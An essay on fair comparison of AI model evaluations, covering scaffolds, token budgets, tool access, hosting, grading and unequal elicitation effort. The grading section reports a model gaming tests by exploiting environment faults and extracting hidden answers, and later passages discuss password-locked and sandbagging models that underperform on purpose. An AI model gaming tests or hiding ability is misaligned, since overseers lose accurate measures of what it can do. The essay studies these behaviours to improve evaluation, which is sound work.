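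Models often don't do best in their own maker's scaffold, so this fit isn't decisive. METR found no clear gain for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code or for GPT-5 in Codex. In *DAR* (2026), a study of reasoning about legal and other rules, three of four Qwen models were most accurate on one numerical task in Anthropic's Claude Code. On one benchmark in *When Agents Fail* (2026), a MiniMax model in Codex beat both of the study's pairings of a model with its maker's scaffold. The same study found that, on 45 software repairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax in Codex but lost to it in OpenCode, although neither model's maker built Codex.

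Liu and Han's data allow a rough estimate of how much more Claude benefits from Claude Code than other companies' models do. On their larger set, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.0 points higher in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent. Of the three models from other companies, two scored lower in Claude Code, by 1.8 and 1.4 points, and one scored 1.6 points higher, an average of about half a point lower. Claude Code therefore raised Claude's score by about 2.5 points relative to the others. This difference is small and partly due to chance, and Opus was too close to a perfect score for any large advantage to show.

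A minimal scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent avoids the favouritism of running both models in Claude Code, but it still puts some models at a disadvantage. A model trained to use particular tools loses them, while a model trained with a bare command line loses nothing. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the purpose is to estimate what an attacker could do, it is a fault, because an attacker who can rent Claude can usually run it in Claude Code too. Another approach is to run every model in every maker's scaffold. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) does this in part, with five models and four scaffolds. This can show that a particular pair works unusually well, but not whether training or engineering is responsible. Finding that out would require testing the same model before and after it was trained in the scaffold, and for commercial models only the developer has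 both versions.

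## Matching budgets, tools, access and grading

Two testers can run the same model in the same scaffold and still get different scores because other parts of their setups differ. An evaluator can match most of these parts, but first has to decide what counts as equal. Inference budgets can be equalised in several reasonable ways, which favour different models.

### Equal tokens, money, time or attempts

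A tester can limit tokens, money, time or attempts. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports several of these for the same runs. It has 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails and bank records. Each model could take up to 500 steps, where a step is one round of looking at the screen and acting. The table gives averages per task.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Output tokens | Cost | Steps |
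|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 224,000 | $72.4 | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 150,000 | $33.6 | 161 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 37,100 | $25.5 | 95 |

Opus 4.8 used six times as many output tokens as GPT-5.5 and cost nearly three times as much, but took about the same number of steps. With a limit of 40,000 output tokens, an average GPT-5.5 run would have finished, but an average Opus 4.8 run would have stopped less than a fifth of the way through. A limit of 110 steps would have affected the two about equally. Between the two Claude models, a token limit favours Opus 4.7 and a step limit favours Opus 4.8.

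A tester who limits tokens also has to decide which ones count. A scaffold usually sends the conversation back to the model at every step, and the provider charges less for text it has already processed and cached. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) gives each agent 100 million tokens per task and counts cached tokens toward that limit. The paper argues that leaving them out would shift an agent's curve along the budget axis without changing its shape. That shift could still affect a comparison if one scaffold resends more text than the other.

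Money is the natural limit for a buyer or an attacker, but prices change. Time depends on server speed, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives as the reason METR does not report how long agents take.

A time or spending limit can also create a difference between two models that would both succeed without it. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If UK AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours or $200, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's runs would have failed, and GPT-6.2 Astra would have scored clearly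 higher instead of tying.

Two testers with the same token budget can still spend it differently, one on a single long attempt and the other on several short ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, and counted the ten as a success if any succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-knowledge questions, splitting the budget raised the average score from 0.42 to 0.61. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, it raised the score only from 0.63 to 0.65.

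Newer models gained less from splitting the budget into several short runs on all five benchmarks in this comparison. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 even did worse with ten short runs, although that result is based on only twelve problems. Allowing many short attempts instead of a single long one therefore tends to favour the older model.

Testers also need to match the feedback models get between attempts. When McFadyen and colleagues told models whether each submission on Humanity's Last Exam was correct, resubmitting added 25 points, compared with 9 points without that feedback. An attacker trying to break into a computer gets such feedback automatically, because the attack either works or fails, but somebody asking a medical question usually doesn't.

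### When the score is still rising at the limit

Any single limit is somewhat arbitrary, so McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at UK AISI, recommend reporting a curve of score against token budget. A tester gives every run a large budget and records how many tokens each run had used when it first reached its final score. At a budget of *t* tokens, the curve shows the average score over all runs, counting a run as zero if it had not reached its final score by *t*. The tester can use one set of long runs to get the result for every smaller budget too.

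To judge whether the budget was large enough, they measure the slope at the end of the curve. With y(cap) for the score at the limit and y(cap/2) for the score at half the limit, the slope is

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call the remaining growth weak if g is below 1. A larger value means that a noticeable share of runs succeeded only in the second half of the budget. There is no reason for such late successes to stop exactly where the tester stopped paying, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

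The slope can show growth that a before-and-after comparison misses. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, raising the budget by 37%, from 7.3 million to 10 million tokens, added 1.3 points on average. At that slope, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points, and every curve flattened early.

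A flat curve is weaker evidence than a rising one, because a cap on turns, a timeout or poor handling of long conversations can also flatten it. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold, and they warn that with a different one, extra tokens might have produced more successes even on HealthBench.

UK AISI has found some of the clearest gains from larger token budgets on cyber tasks. In March 2026, UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security firm Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. On two simulated networks, UK AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau.

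A single run at these budgets is affordable, with runs at 50 million tokens costing about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluations become expensive when they include many tasks and repeated runs. Irregular suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed, and it rises again at large budgets once most of the extra money goes to runs that will fail anyway. The budget with the lowest cost per success can be well below the one at which a model stops improving, so an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do needs the larger budget.

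A small shared budget also understates the difference between a new model and an older comparator. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks, measured at 80% success, from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend in improvement across models released over the past year also appears about 60% steeper at the larger budget. This is because tasks that take people longer also need more tokens, so a fixed limit first cuts off the longest tasks, which only the stronger model could have solved.

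UK AISI nevertheless keeps the 2.5-million limit for its long-run trend. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the limit keeps results comparable over time, and that without it the newest models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a time horizon. It also says that the limit understates what the models can do. The limit is sensible for a trend line, but a developer could not use the resulting score to show that a model falls short of a dangerous level of ability.

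An evaluator who plots both models' scores over the same range of budgets can see whether the choice of budget affects the ranking. If one model leads at every budget, the ranking holds across the range, but if the curves cross, it holds only for a stated budget. The curves cross on OSWorld 2.0, where GPT-5.5 leads at about 37,000 output tokens and the Claude Opus models lead at much larger budgets. If full curves are too expensive, a tester can repeat one measurement with a larger limit, as METR did with Claude Code.

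### Tools and leaked answers

Two setups can offer the same tools but differ in how a model may use them. On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 always sends several actions to the computer in one step, but Claude models do so only if the tester switches the option on. Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of the tasks with the option off and 18.2% with it on. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%, so Opus 4.7 leads by about 1 point or about 5, depending on the setting. Switching the option on seems fairer, because a 500-step limit lets a model do far more work if it can take several actions per step.

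*LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) gives its agent a command line on OSWorld 2.0, while the main official baselines typically use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. Comparing its score with theirs can show that the whole system is better, but not that the model is.

Web access is another problem because the answers to many public benchmarks are online. SWE-bench Pro consists of repairs to real software, so the correct repair often exists in the project's later history. Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, examined successful runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and found that in 63% of them the model had retrieved the repair rather than worked it out. Cursor then sealed the project histories and restricted internet access.

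| Model | Open access | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Opus leads Composer by 12 points when both have open access and by 19 when both have restricted access. If one tester had restricted Opus's access and another had left Composer's open, Composer would have appeared to lead by 2 points.

The table also suggests that Opus could solve most of those problems without looking up the answer. If every retrieved repair had become a failure, its score would have fallen to about 32%, but it fell only to 73%. The 14-point drop may overstate its dependence on leaked answers, because the restrictions could also have blocked documentation that a programmer might legitimately consult.

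To match tools, testers need the same list of tools, the same rules for using them and the same blocked pages. Blocked pages are hard to match over time because, as Epoch AI points out, somebody has to maintain the list continuously. Two testers who run a benchmark a year apart may therefore block different pages. Errors in the test environment can have the same effect as web access. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench because its test environment contained the projects' future changes, which the model read.

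### Access to the model

Testers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that accepts a prompt over the internet and returns the model's reply. Any company can host a model whose weights are public, and some hosts do it badly. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond through many hosts, using the same prompts and questions. The Decoder reports that in Epoch AI's charts, GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some hosts and below 40% with others.

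Several faults contributed to such differences. Some hosts rejected requests when too many arrived at once, and others returned empty or incomplete answers. Some cut answers off below the maximum length they advertised. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. It did this to measure the hosts, and it normally clears such errors before publishing a model's score. A tester who followed the same rule without checking the logs could conclude that GLM-4.6 is half as good as it is.

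A setting that never reaches the model is harder to notice. The reasoning setting for gpt-oss was lost between an intermediary, OpenRouter, and the host, Amazon Bedrock. The only clue was that the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels, so someone who tested only "high" would have had no sign of the problem.

The format of API requests also affects scores. Most hosts accept a standard format, ChatCompletions, which lets a tester run many models with the same code. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench between its own API implementation and the standard one. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer format. Both figures are self-reported and come from different benchmarks, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a shared format can lower some models' scores much more than others'.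 A plausible cause is discarded reasoning, which also lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Equal access is better understood as giving each model an interface that works properly for it, rather than giving every model the same one. A tester can check an interface by first using it to reproduce a score the developer has published. The developer's own API is a useful reference, but testers with secret questions may not want to send them there. METR, for example, requires a host that does not retain its data. Epoch AI found that hosts served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than established models, so testing in the first weeks after a release tends to put a new open model at a disadvantage against an older one.

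### Memory, hardware and lost runs

Coding agents install programs and run tests inside a container, an isolated part of a computer with its own allowance of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports testing one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six allowances. The model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest allowance, under which the system shut a container down as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of tasks under the strictest allowance and 0.5% with no limit.

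Preventing crashes explains only part of the 6-point difference. When Anthropic tripled the recommended resources, errors fell to 2.1%, but the change in score was within what chance could produce, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. With still more resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points and the score rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let agents use methods that had been impossible before.

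On one statistics task, some models begin by installing a large set of Python libraries, which exhausts a small memory allowance before they write any code. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory, so a small allowance favours them. Anthropic saw the effect run in the same direction in several of its own models, though its size varied. It did not test other companies' models rigorously, so it is unknown whether memory alone can reverse a ranking between two companies' models.

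Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a set allowance of computing resources and stopping it only if it exceeds a higher limit. The two levels should be close enough that scores at one differ from scores at the other by no more than chance. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched these settings. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, a fivefold increase in memory added only 1.5 points. Scores also vary by chance from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that single-run scores had standard deviations above 1.5 points, even at the temperature setting meant to make a model's output least random.

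Anthropic has also noticed scores changing with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though it has not measured the effect. A developer can reserve hardware for its own tests, but outside testers can't easily do so. If a developer runs its own model on reserved hardware and a rival model through a public API, a time limit may lower only the rival model's score.

Testers must also treat lost runs the same way for every model. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an infrastructure problem ended one of GPT-6 Astra's twelve runs in the Zero Energy test. UK AISI left that run out and reported 11 successes out of 11. Counting it as a failure would have given 92%. By contrast, *RSIAgent* (2026) gives a zero to an OSWorld 2.0 task whose setup failed, which lowers the score by at most 1.2 points because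 there are 82 tasks. Either rule is defensible, but applying one to the new model and the other to the comparator creates a difference in scores that doesn't come from the models.

### Refusals

A benchmark that counts refusals as failures measures willingness as well as ability. Suppose model A could solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses a third of them regardless of difficulty, while model B could solve 50% and refuses none. A would score 40% and B would score 50%, even though A is more capable.

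Leaving out the refused tasks would recover A's 60%, but only because refusals in this example are unrelated to difficulty. In practice, a model may refuse the most alarming requests, and these may also be the hardest, in which case its score on the rest would overstate its ability. The evaluator can still calculate that A's ability is between 40%, if it would have failed every refused task, and 73%, if it would have solved them all. A comparison model at 50% falls within that range, so the test does not establish which model is more capable.

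Developers can remove this uncertainty by providing a helpful-only model, which has different weights from the public one, or by disabling classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous activity. Disabling classifiers leaves the model unchanged, so it can still refuse on its own. A report should therefore state which of the two methods was used.

UK AISI disabled the cyber safeguards of all the models it tested on Zero Energy, and warns that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards on, as in public use. It also turned off GPT-6 Astra's classifiers for a test of unauthorised attacks. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that this measures what the model attempts when nothing intervenes. OpenAI gave METR both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version to test.

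Access to a model without safeguards usually depends on the developer's cooperation. When a company tests its own model without safeguards but a rival's public model with them, the rival model's refusals look like inability. The transcripts normally show explicit refusals and runs that a filter cut off, so the tester should report how often these happened for each model.

### Grading

Grading is often the easiest part of a setup to match, because a tester who has kept the answers can regrade them. It can also change a result more than budgets, tools or access can. METR (2026) obtained three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs, depending on how it treated cheating.

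| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Run discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one case, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting such a run as a failure assumes that Sol could not have solved the task honestly. Cursor's experiment suggests that this can be too harsh, at least for a different model on different tasks. Counting the run as a success gives credit for a skill the task was not meant to test. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the confidence interval is so wide.

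Sol's rank among its competitors also depends on this choice. Under the standard rule, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put Sol far above both models' published results, but those results use the standard rule, so a fair comparison would have to regrade the Claude models too. Sol would probably still gain the most, since METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in ReAct.

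The search for cheating also has to be equally thorough for each model. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review. If the comparison model's runs were searched less thoroughly, it could keep successes that the newer model would lose. METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It concludes that Sol is not far beyond other leading models, but bases this on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend instead.

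Grading can be faulty even when it is the same for every model. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If a faulty test accepts only the original repair, for example, a model that found that repair online will score higher than one that wrote a different but correct solution.

On OSWorld 2.0, the largest difference comes from partial credit. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average, and a model receives a score from 0 to 1 on each task. The full-completion figure is the share of tasks with a score of exactly 1, while the partial-credit figure is the average score across all tasks. A model that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would get 96% for partial credit and 0% for full completion.

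Claude Opus 4.8's best runs scored 20.6% for full completion and 54.8% for partial credit. OpenAI's published figure of 72.6% is a partial-credit score for a different model. Comparing the two partial-credit scores gives OpenAI's model a lead of about 18 points, whereas comparing 72.6% with 20.6% would give 52. Differences in tools, budget or even the list of tasks may still account for part of the 18-point gap. *RSIAgent*, for example, uses 82 of the 108 tasks, in a later release of the benchmark.

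The choice of metric can affect a ranking even when both models are scored on the same one. Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 by 5 points on full completion but trails by 0.6 on partial credit, a gap too small to mean anything. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% on full completion and 53.3% on partial credit for its largest model, which puts it slightly ahead of Opus 4.8 on one measure and slightly behind on the other. Full completion is the better guide for somebody who needs finished work. Partial credit is more informative about weak models, which might otherwise all score near zero.

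Some checkpoints also need a language model as judge. XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas *LongHorizon-Harness* used the same Qwen model as agent, judge and simulated user. Judged checkpoints make up 11.5% of the total marks, so a different judge could change a partial-credit score by at most that much. The full-completion score could change by more, because one disputed checkpoint can turn a completed task into a failure.

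## Accounting for unequal fine-tuning and elicitation

A tester can copy a token limit or a grading rule, but elicitation is harder to match because people work on it for days or weeks, discard most of what they try and report the best result. A developer has usually done far more of this work on its own model than on the other model, and that imbalance can bias a comparison just as different scaffolds can.

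### Why more tries give a higher score

Suppose two models are equally capable, and a tester can run each with many combinations of prompt, tools and fine-tuning recipe. Each combination is equally likely to score anywhere between 40 and 60. Trying one combination gives a score of 50 on average, so a tester who tries several and reports the best will average more than 50.

The best of n tries falls below a given point only if all n tries do. For a point that lies a fraction x of the way from 40 to 60, the probability of this is xⁿ. Averaging over all points puts the best try n/(n + 1) of the way up the range, so

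expected best = 40 + 20 × n/(n + 1)

| Configurations tried | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 53.3 |
| 4 | 56.0 |
| 9 | 58.0 |
| 19 | 59.0 |
| 99 | 59.8 |

If two equally able models have configurations with scores spread evenly between 40 and 60, and a developer takes the best of nineteen configurations for its own model but tries only one on the comparator, its own model will lead by 9 points on average. The same imbalance can hide a real difference. If the comparator's configurations instead score between 44 and 64, it is 4 points better when both models get the same number of tries, but with one try against nineteen it loses by 54 to 59 on average.

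The first few tries produce most of the gain. The second adds 3.3 points, while the tenth adds about 0.2. Giving the comparator four tries therefore reduces the expected false lead from 9 points to 3, and takes much less work than matching all nineteen.

The 59 could also come from either a real difference between configurations or chance. If some configurations really are better than others, anyone who adopts the winner will keep getting about 59. If they are all equally good, the winner was lucky and will average 50 when rerun. A tester can check which is true by rerunning the winning configuration, preferably on tasks that weren't used to choose it.

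### Unequal tuning in earlier research

Machine learning researchers faced this problem well before anyone built agents from language models. They would propose a new kind of neural network, tune it carefully, and compare it with published results for an older kind. Tuning means choosing hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, such as how much the network changes after each mistake.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retuned three kinds of network with the same automated tool. The LSTM was the established design. Better results had been reported for two newer designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and a cell found by automated search (NAS). The table gives test perplexity on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, for networks of 24 to 28 million parameters. Perplexity measures how badly a network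 predicts the next word, so lower is better.

| Network | Earlier published result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The LSTM went from last to first, improving by 10.7 points while the RHN improved by only 3.2. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their own setup favoured the LSTM, but thought it more likely that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it extensively, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". Better design choices around the networks also contributed, so extra tries alone do not explain the 10.7 points. Luck explains little of the gain, since results typically varied by only about 0.4 points when they retrained the winning networks from new random starting points.

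They also tested a one-layer LSTM on a second collection of text, Wikitext-2. It scored 76.3 with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for Wikitext-2 (lower is better). The RHN, tuned for Wikitext-2, scored 75.6, so the LSTM would have narrowly lost with the borrowed settings but won by almost 10 points with its own. A comparator may be similarly underrated when it runs with a prompt or scaffold written for another model.

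Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, did the same for generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. With the same architecture and enough tuning and restarts, most GAN variants reached similar scores, and none consistently beat an early version. The best variant could depend on how many settings the researchers tried, so Lucic and colleagues recommend reporting the distribution of results instead of only the best result.

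The invented example can easily produce this kind of reversal. Suppose model A's configurations score between 40 and 60, as before, and model D's score between 20 and 70. With one try each, A leads by 50 to 45. They tie at two tries, and D leads by 60 to 56 at four. Each comparison is fair because both models get equal effort, but the winner depends on how much effort they get.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed plotting the expected best score against the number of settings tried. In one of their examples, a simple classifier beat a neural network when researchers could try up to about ten settings, and lost to it when they could try more. Their method also lets a tester correct for unequal effort afterwards, if the tester kept every score. With N recorded scores sorted from lowest to highest as v₁ to v_N, the expected best of k tries is

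Σ vᵢ × [(i/N)ᵏ − ((i − 1)/N)ᵏ]

For example, suppose a developer tried five configurations on its own model, which scored 42, 47, 50, 55 and 58. It tried only two on the comparator, and the better one scored 55. The published result would be 58 against 55. With k = 2, the formula gives 53.6 for the developer's model, so at equal effort the comparator is slightly ahead. The correction is rough with so few tries, and it assumes that each try is a random draw. In practice, engineers learn from their failures, so later attempts tend to be better.

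### Low and high elicitation of the same model

For current models, elicitation consists mostly of scaffolding, prompting and further training. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives an idea of how much this can affect scores. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and stopped each attempt at 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The model scored about 33%, while the best entry on the public leaderboard known to use the same model scored 62.2%.

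The 29-point gap involves no fine-tuning. According to Pimpale and colleagues, the best scaffolds typically use more computation and give the model more ways to act. They often build in knowledge of the benchmark too, with separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. Nobody varied these one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. The 62.2% is also the best of many teams' entries, which makes it a best-of-n score, as in the invented example, while the 33% comes from one team that was not trying to win. The gap is still large enough to reverse a comparison. A rival model at 50% would look much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or clearly worse, depending on which of the two scores was used.

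They then forecast what models would score in January 2026 with low and with high elicitation. The forecasts were 54% and 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They suggest that the Cybench forecasts are closer together because people had put far less effort into that benchmark. A small difference between low and high elicitation can therefore mean that better elicitation would barely raise a model's score, or that nobody has tried hard to raise it.

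Development effort was also unequal within a single team in METR's original time-horizon study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The paper reports that OpenAI's o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received about two to three engineer-weeks of development, while the other models used the same scaffolding with at most minor changes. Most models ran in a basic scaffold, but o1 ran in Triframe and its predecessor, o1-preview, in another special scaffold, because both seemed to struggle as agents in the basic one.

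| Model | 50% time horizon | Elicitation work |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 39 minutes | two to three engineer-weeks |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29 minutes | minor changes at most |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original) | 18 minutes | two to three engineer-weeks |
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | minor changes at most |

METR had good reason to treat o1 differently, because a scaffold that o1 could not use properly would have understated its ability. But o1's horizon is only about a third longer than the new Sonnet's, and similar work on the new Sonnet might have closed that gap. Such work is less likely to have closed the fourfold gap between GPT-4o and o1. The original Sonnet's extra weeks may also have helped other models, because most of them used the same basic scaffold. METR describes its results as a reasonable lower bound and warns that some models may be somewhat more capable than they appear.

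Uneven effort has less effect on the trend METR was trying to measure. Kwa and colleagues calculate that if every time horizon were half as long, AI systems would reach month-long tasks about 0.6 years later, whereas doubling the doubling time would delay them by 4.8 years. Effort would distort the trend if it rose or fell steadily from older models to newer ones. The two models that received the most work are neither the oldest nor the newest in the series, so there is no obvious distortion of this kind.

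METR also developed its scaffolds on a separate set of tasks. This removes most of the risk of choosing a scaffold that scored well on the evaluation tasks by luck, but it does not equalize the effort between models.

### What published evaluations disclose

Anyone who takes a comparator's score from the academic literature needs to know how hard the researchers tried to elicit the model. *Frontier Lag*, an audit by Gringras and Salahshoor, shows that papers seldom give enough detail to tell. It covers 18,574 papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. Starace gives its size as 4,766 papers, which counts only those whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could retrieve.

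In that subset, 21% of the papers on models with a reasoning mode disclose whether it was on. About 6% of the papers on models that can use tools disclose whether the model had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers, or 1.2%, report every part of the configuration that applied to their model. Readers of the other papers can't tell how much elicitation a score reflects.

The audit compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and gives GPT-5 a score of 150. Its main result is that the median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, about 1.3 times the distance from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. The 10.45-point figure depends heavily on assumed test dates. Fewer than a fifth of the full texts give a test date, and the audit assumes that the remaining papers tested their models 180 days before publication.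 Among 746 papers that do give a date, the median gap is only 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may choose models more carefully, so the median gap for the whole set could lie between the two figures.

Cost is one plausible reason for the lag, since running an evaluation on a leading reasoning model can cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as running it on a smaller model from the same company. There is no sign that researchers picked weak models to reach negative conclusions. Papers with negative conclusions tested models no further behind the best than papers with positive ones did, within the margin of error.

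*Frontier Lag* does not measure whether researchers who tested two models worked equally hard on both, so it can't show how much unequal effort biases the comparison. It does show that published scores are poor baselines. A developer that elicits its own new model thoroughly and takes the rival's score from a typical paper is probably comparing its model with one that was elicited less thoroughly.

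The paper also shows how small shortfalls can accumulate. If a setup has nine parts and each keeps 95% of the score the model could have had, 63% of that score remains, and at 90% per part, 39% remains. Two equally able models could then look very different even though neither setup had a serious fault. The calculation assumes that the parts act independently, but in fact a longer budget can make up for a weaker scaffold. In the paper's worked example, the score on SWE-bench Verified falls from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps. Three of those steps replace the model with an older one and the other six are estimates, so the drop is not a measured elicitation gap.

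### Recovering an ability that somebody hid

Nobody knows an ordinary model's best possible score, so nobody can say how much of the elicitation gap a method has closed. Some researchers have got round this by hiding an ability on purpose. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The score with the password is the known target, which an evaluator tries to reach without the password.

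Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations of the task was often enough to recover the full ability. A few examples could hardly have taught the skill from scratch, so the training must have revealed something the model could already do. Training on one locked skill sometimes unlocked others, even ones with a different password. Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to grade the model's answers, often worked without demonstrations. But the researchers warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations. This matters most for models that outperform the people testing them, because those people can't write the demonstrations.

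*The Elicitation Game* compared fine-tuning with methods that take fewer resources and added a stronger lock, which disrupts the model's internal processing when it would otherwise use the skill without the password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability under both kinds of lock, but steering (adding a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity as it runs) did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability behind the stronger lock. Combining methods helped, but the paper recommends fine-tuning whenever testers have the access it requires.

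In a later experiment, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify which ones did. Prompting often failed to bring out the hidden ability. Training on a single correct demonstration consistently restored full performance, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been underperforming deliberately.

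That last result is the most relevant for comparing ordinary models, because it means a model can have unused ability that nobody concealed and that a little training can bring out. If a developer fine-tunes its own model for a test and only prompts the comparator, part of its model's lead may come from ability that the comparator also has.

We can't tell from these experiments how large a part. Their locks hide a complete skill that the model is known to have, and one good example may be enough to bring it back. An ordinary model that fails a ten-hour hacking task may have most of the necessary skills but never have learned to combine them, in which case a few demonstrations may help very little. Prompting could also work better on ordinary models than on locked ones, because nobody has trained the ordinary models to resist it. The experiments do show that failure under prompting is weak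 evidence of inability, at least for tasks such as writing code.

### Why equal spending is not equal elicitation

One remedy is to fine-tune both models with the same examples, amount of computation and number of engineer-weeks. This is better than fine-tuning only one, but either model can still end up further from its best score than the other.

Giving two models the same fine-tuning may not remove the bias from a comparison, because they may have had different post-training. Post-training is the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned to predict text, to teach it to follow instructions, reason at length or use tools. A model with months of post-training on agent tasks may have little left to gain from fine-tuning, while one trained mainly for conversation may have a lot. Suppose the first scores 4 points below its best and the second 20 points below, and a week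 of fine-tuning halves each gap. The first is then 2 points short and the second 10, so the error in the comparison has fallen from 16 points to 8 but still favours the first model.

Models also respond differently to the same recipe, just as the LSTM did badly on Wikitext-2 with settings chosen for another dataset. Trying the same number of recipes on each model doesn't fully solve this, because some models are harder to tune. Lucic and colleagues accept that GANs with fewer settings had an advantage in their study, because practitioners would face the same difficulty. That is sensible for choosing which model to work with, but less so for estimating what a determined attacker could achieve, who may keep trying long after a fixed number of attempts.

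A model's maker has further advantages that don't appear in a budget. It knows the exact format of the tools and conversations used in training, and it has the training data, the reinforcement learning software and a record of what failed. *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs* (2018) simulates a researcher who has a limited number of tries and uses the first ones on settings that earlier papers had found to work. A developer already knows such settings for its own model, while an outsider with the same budget has to use part of it to find them.

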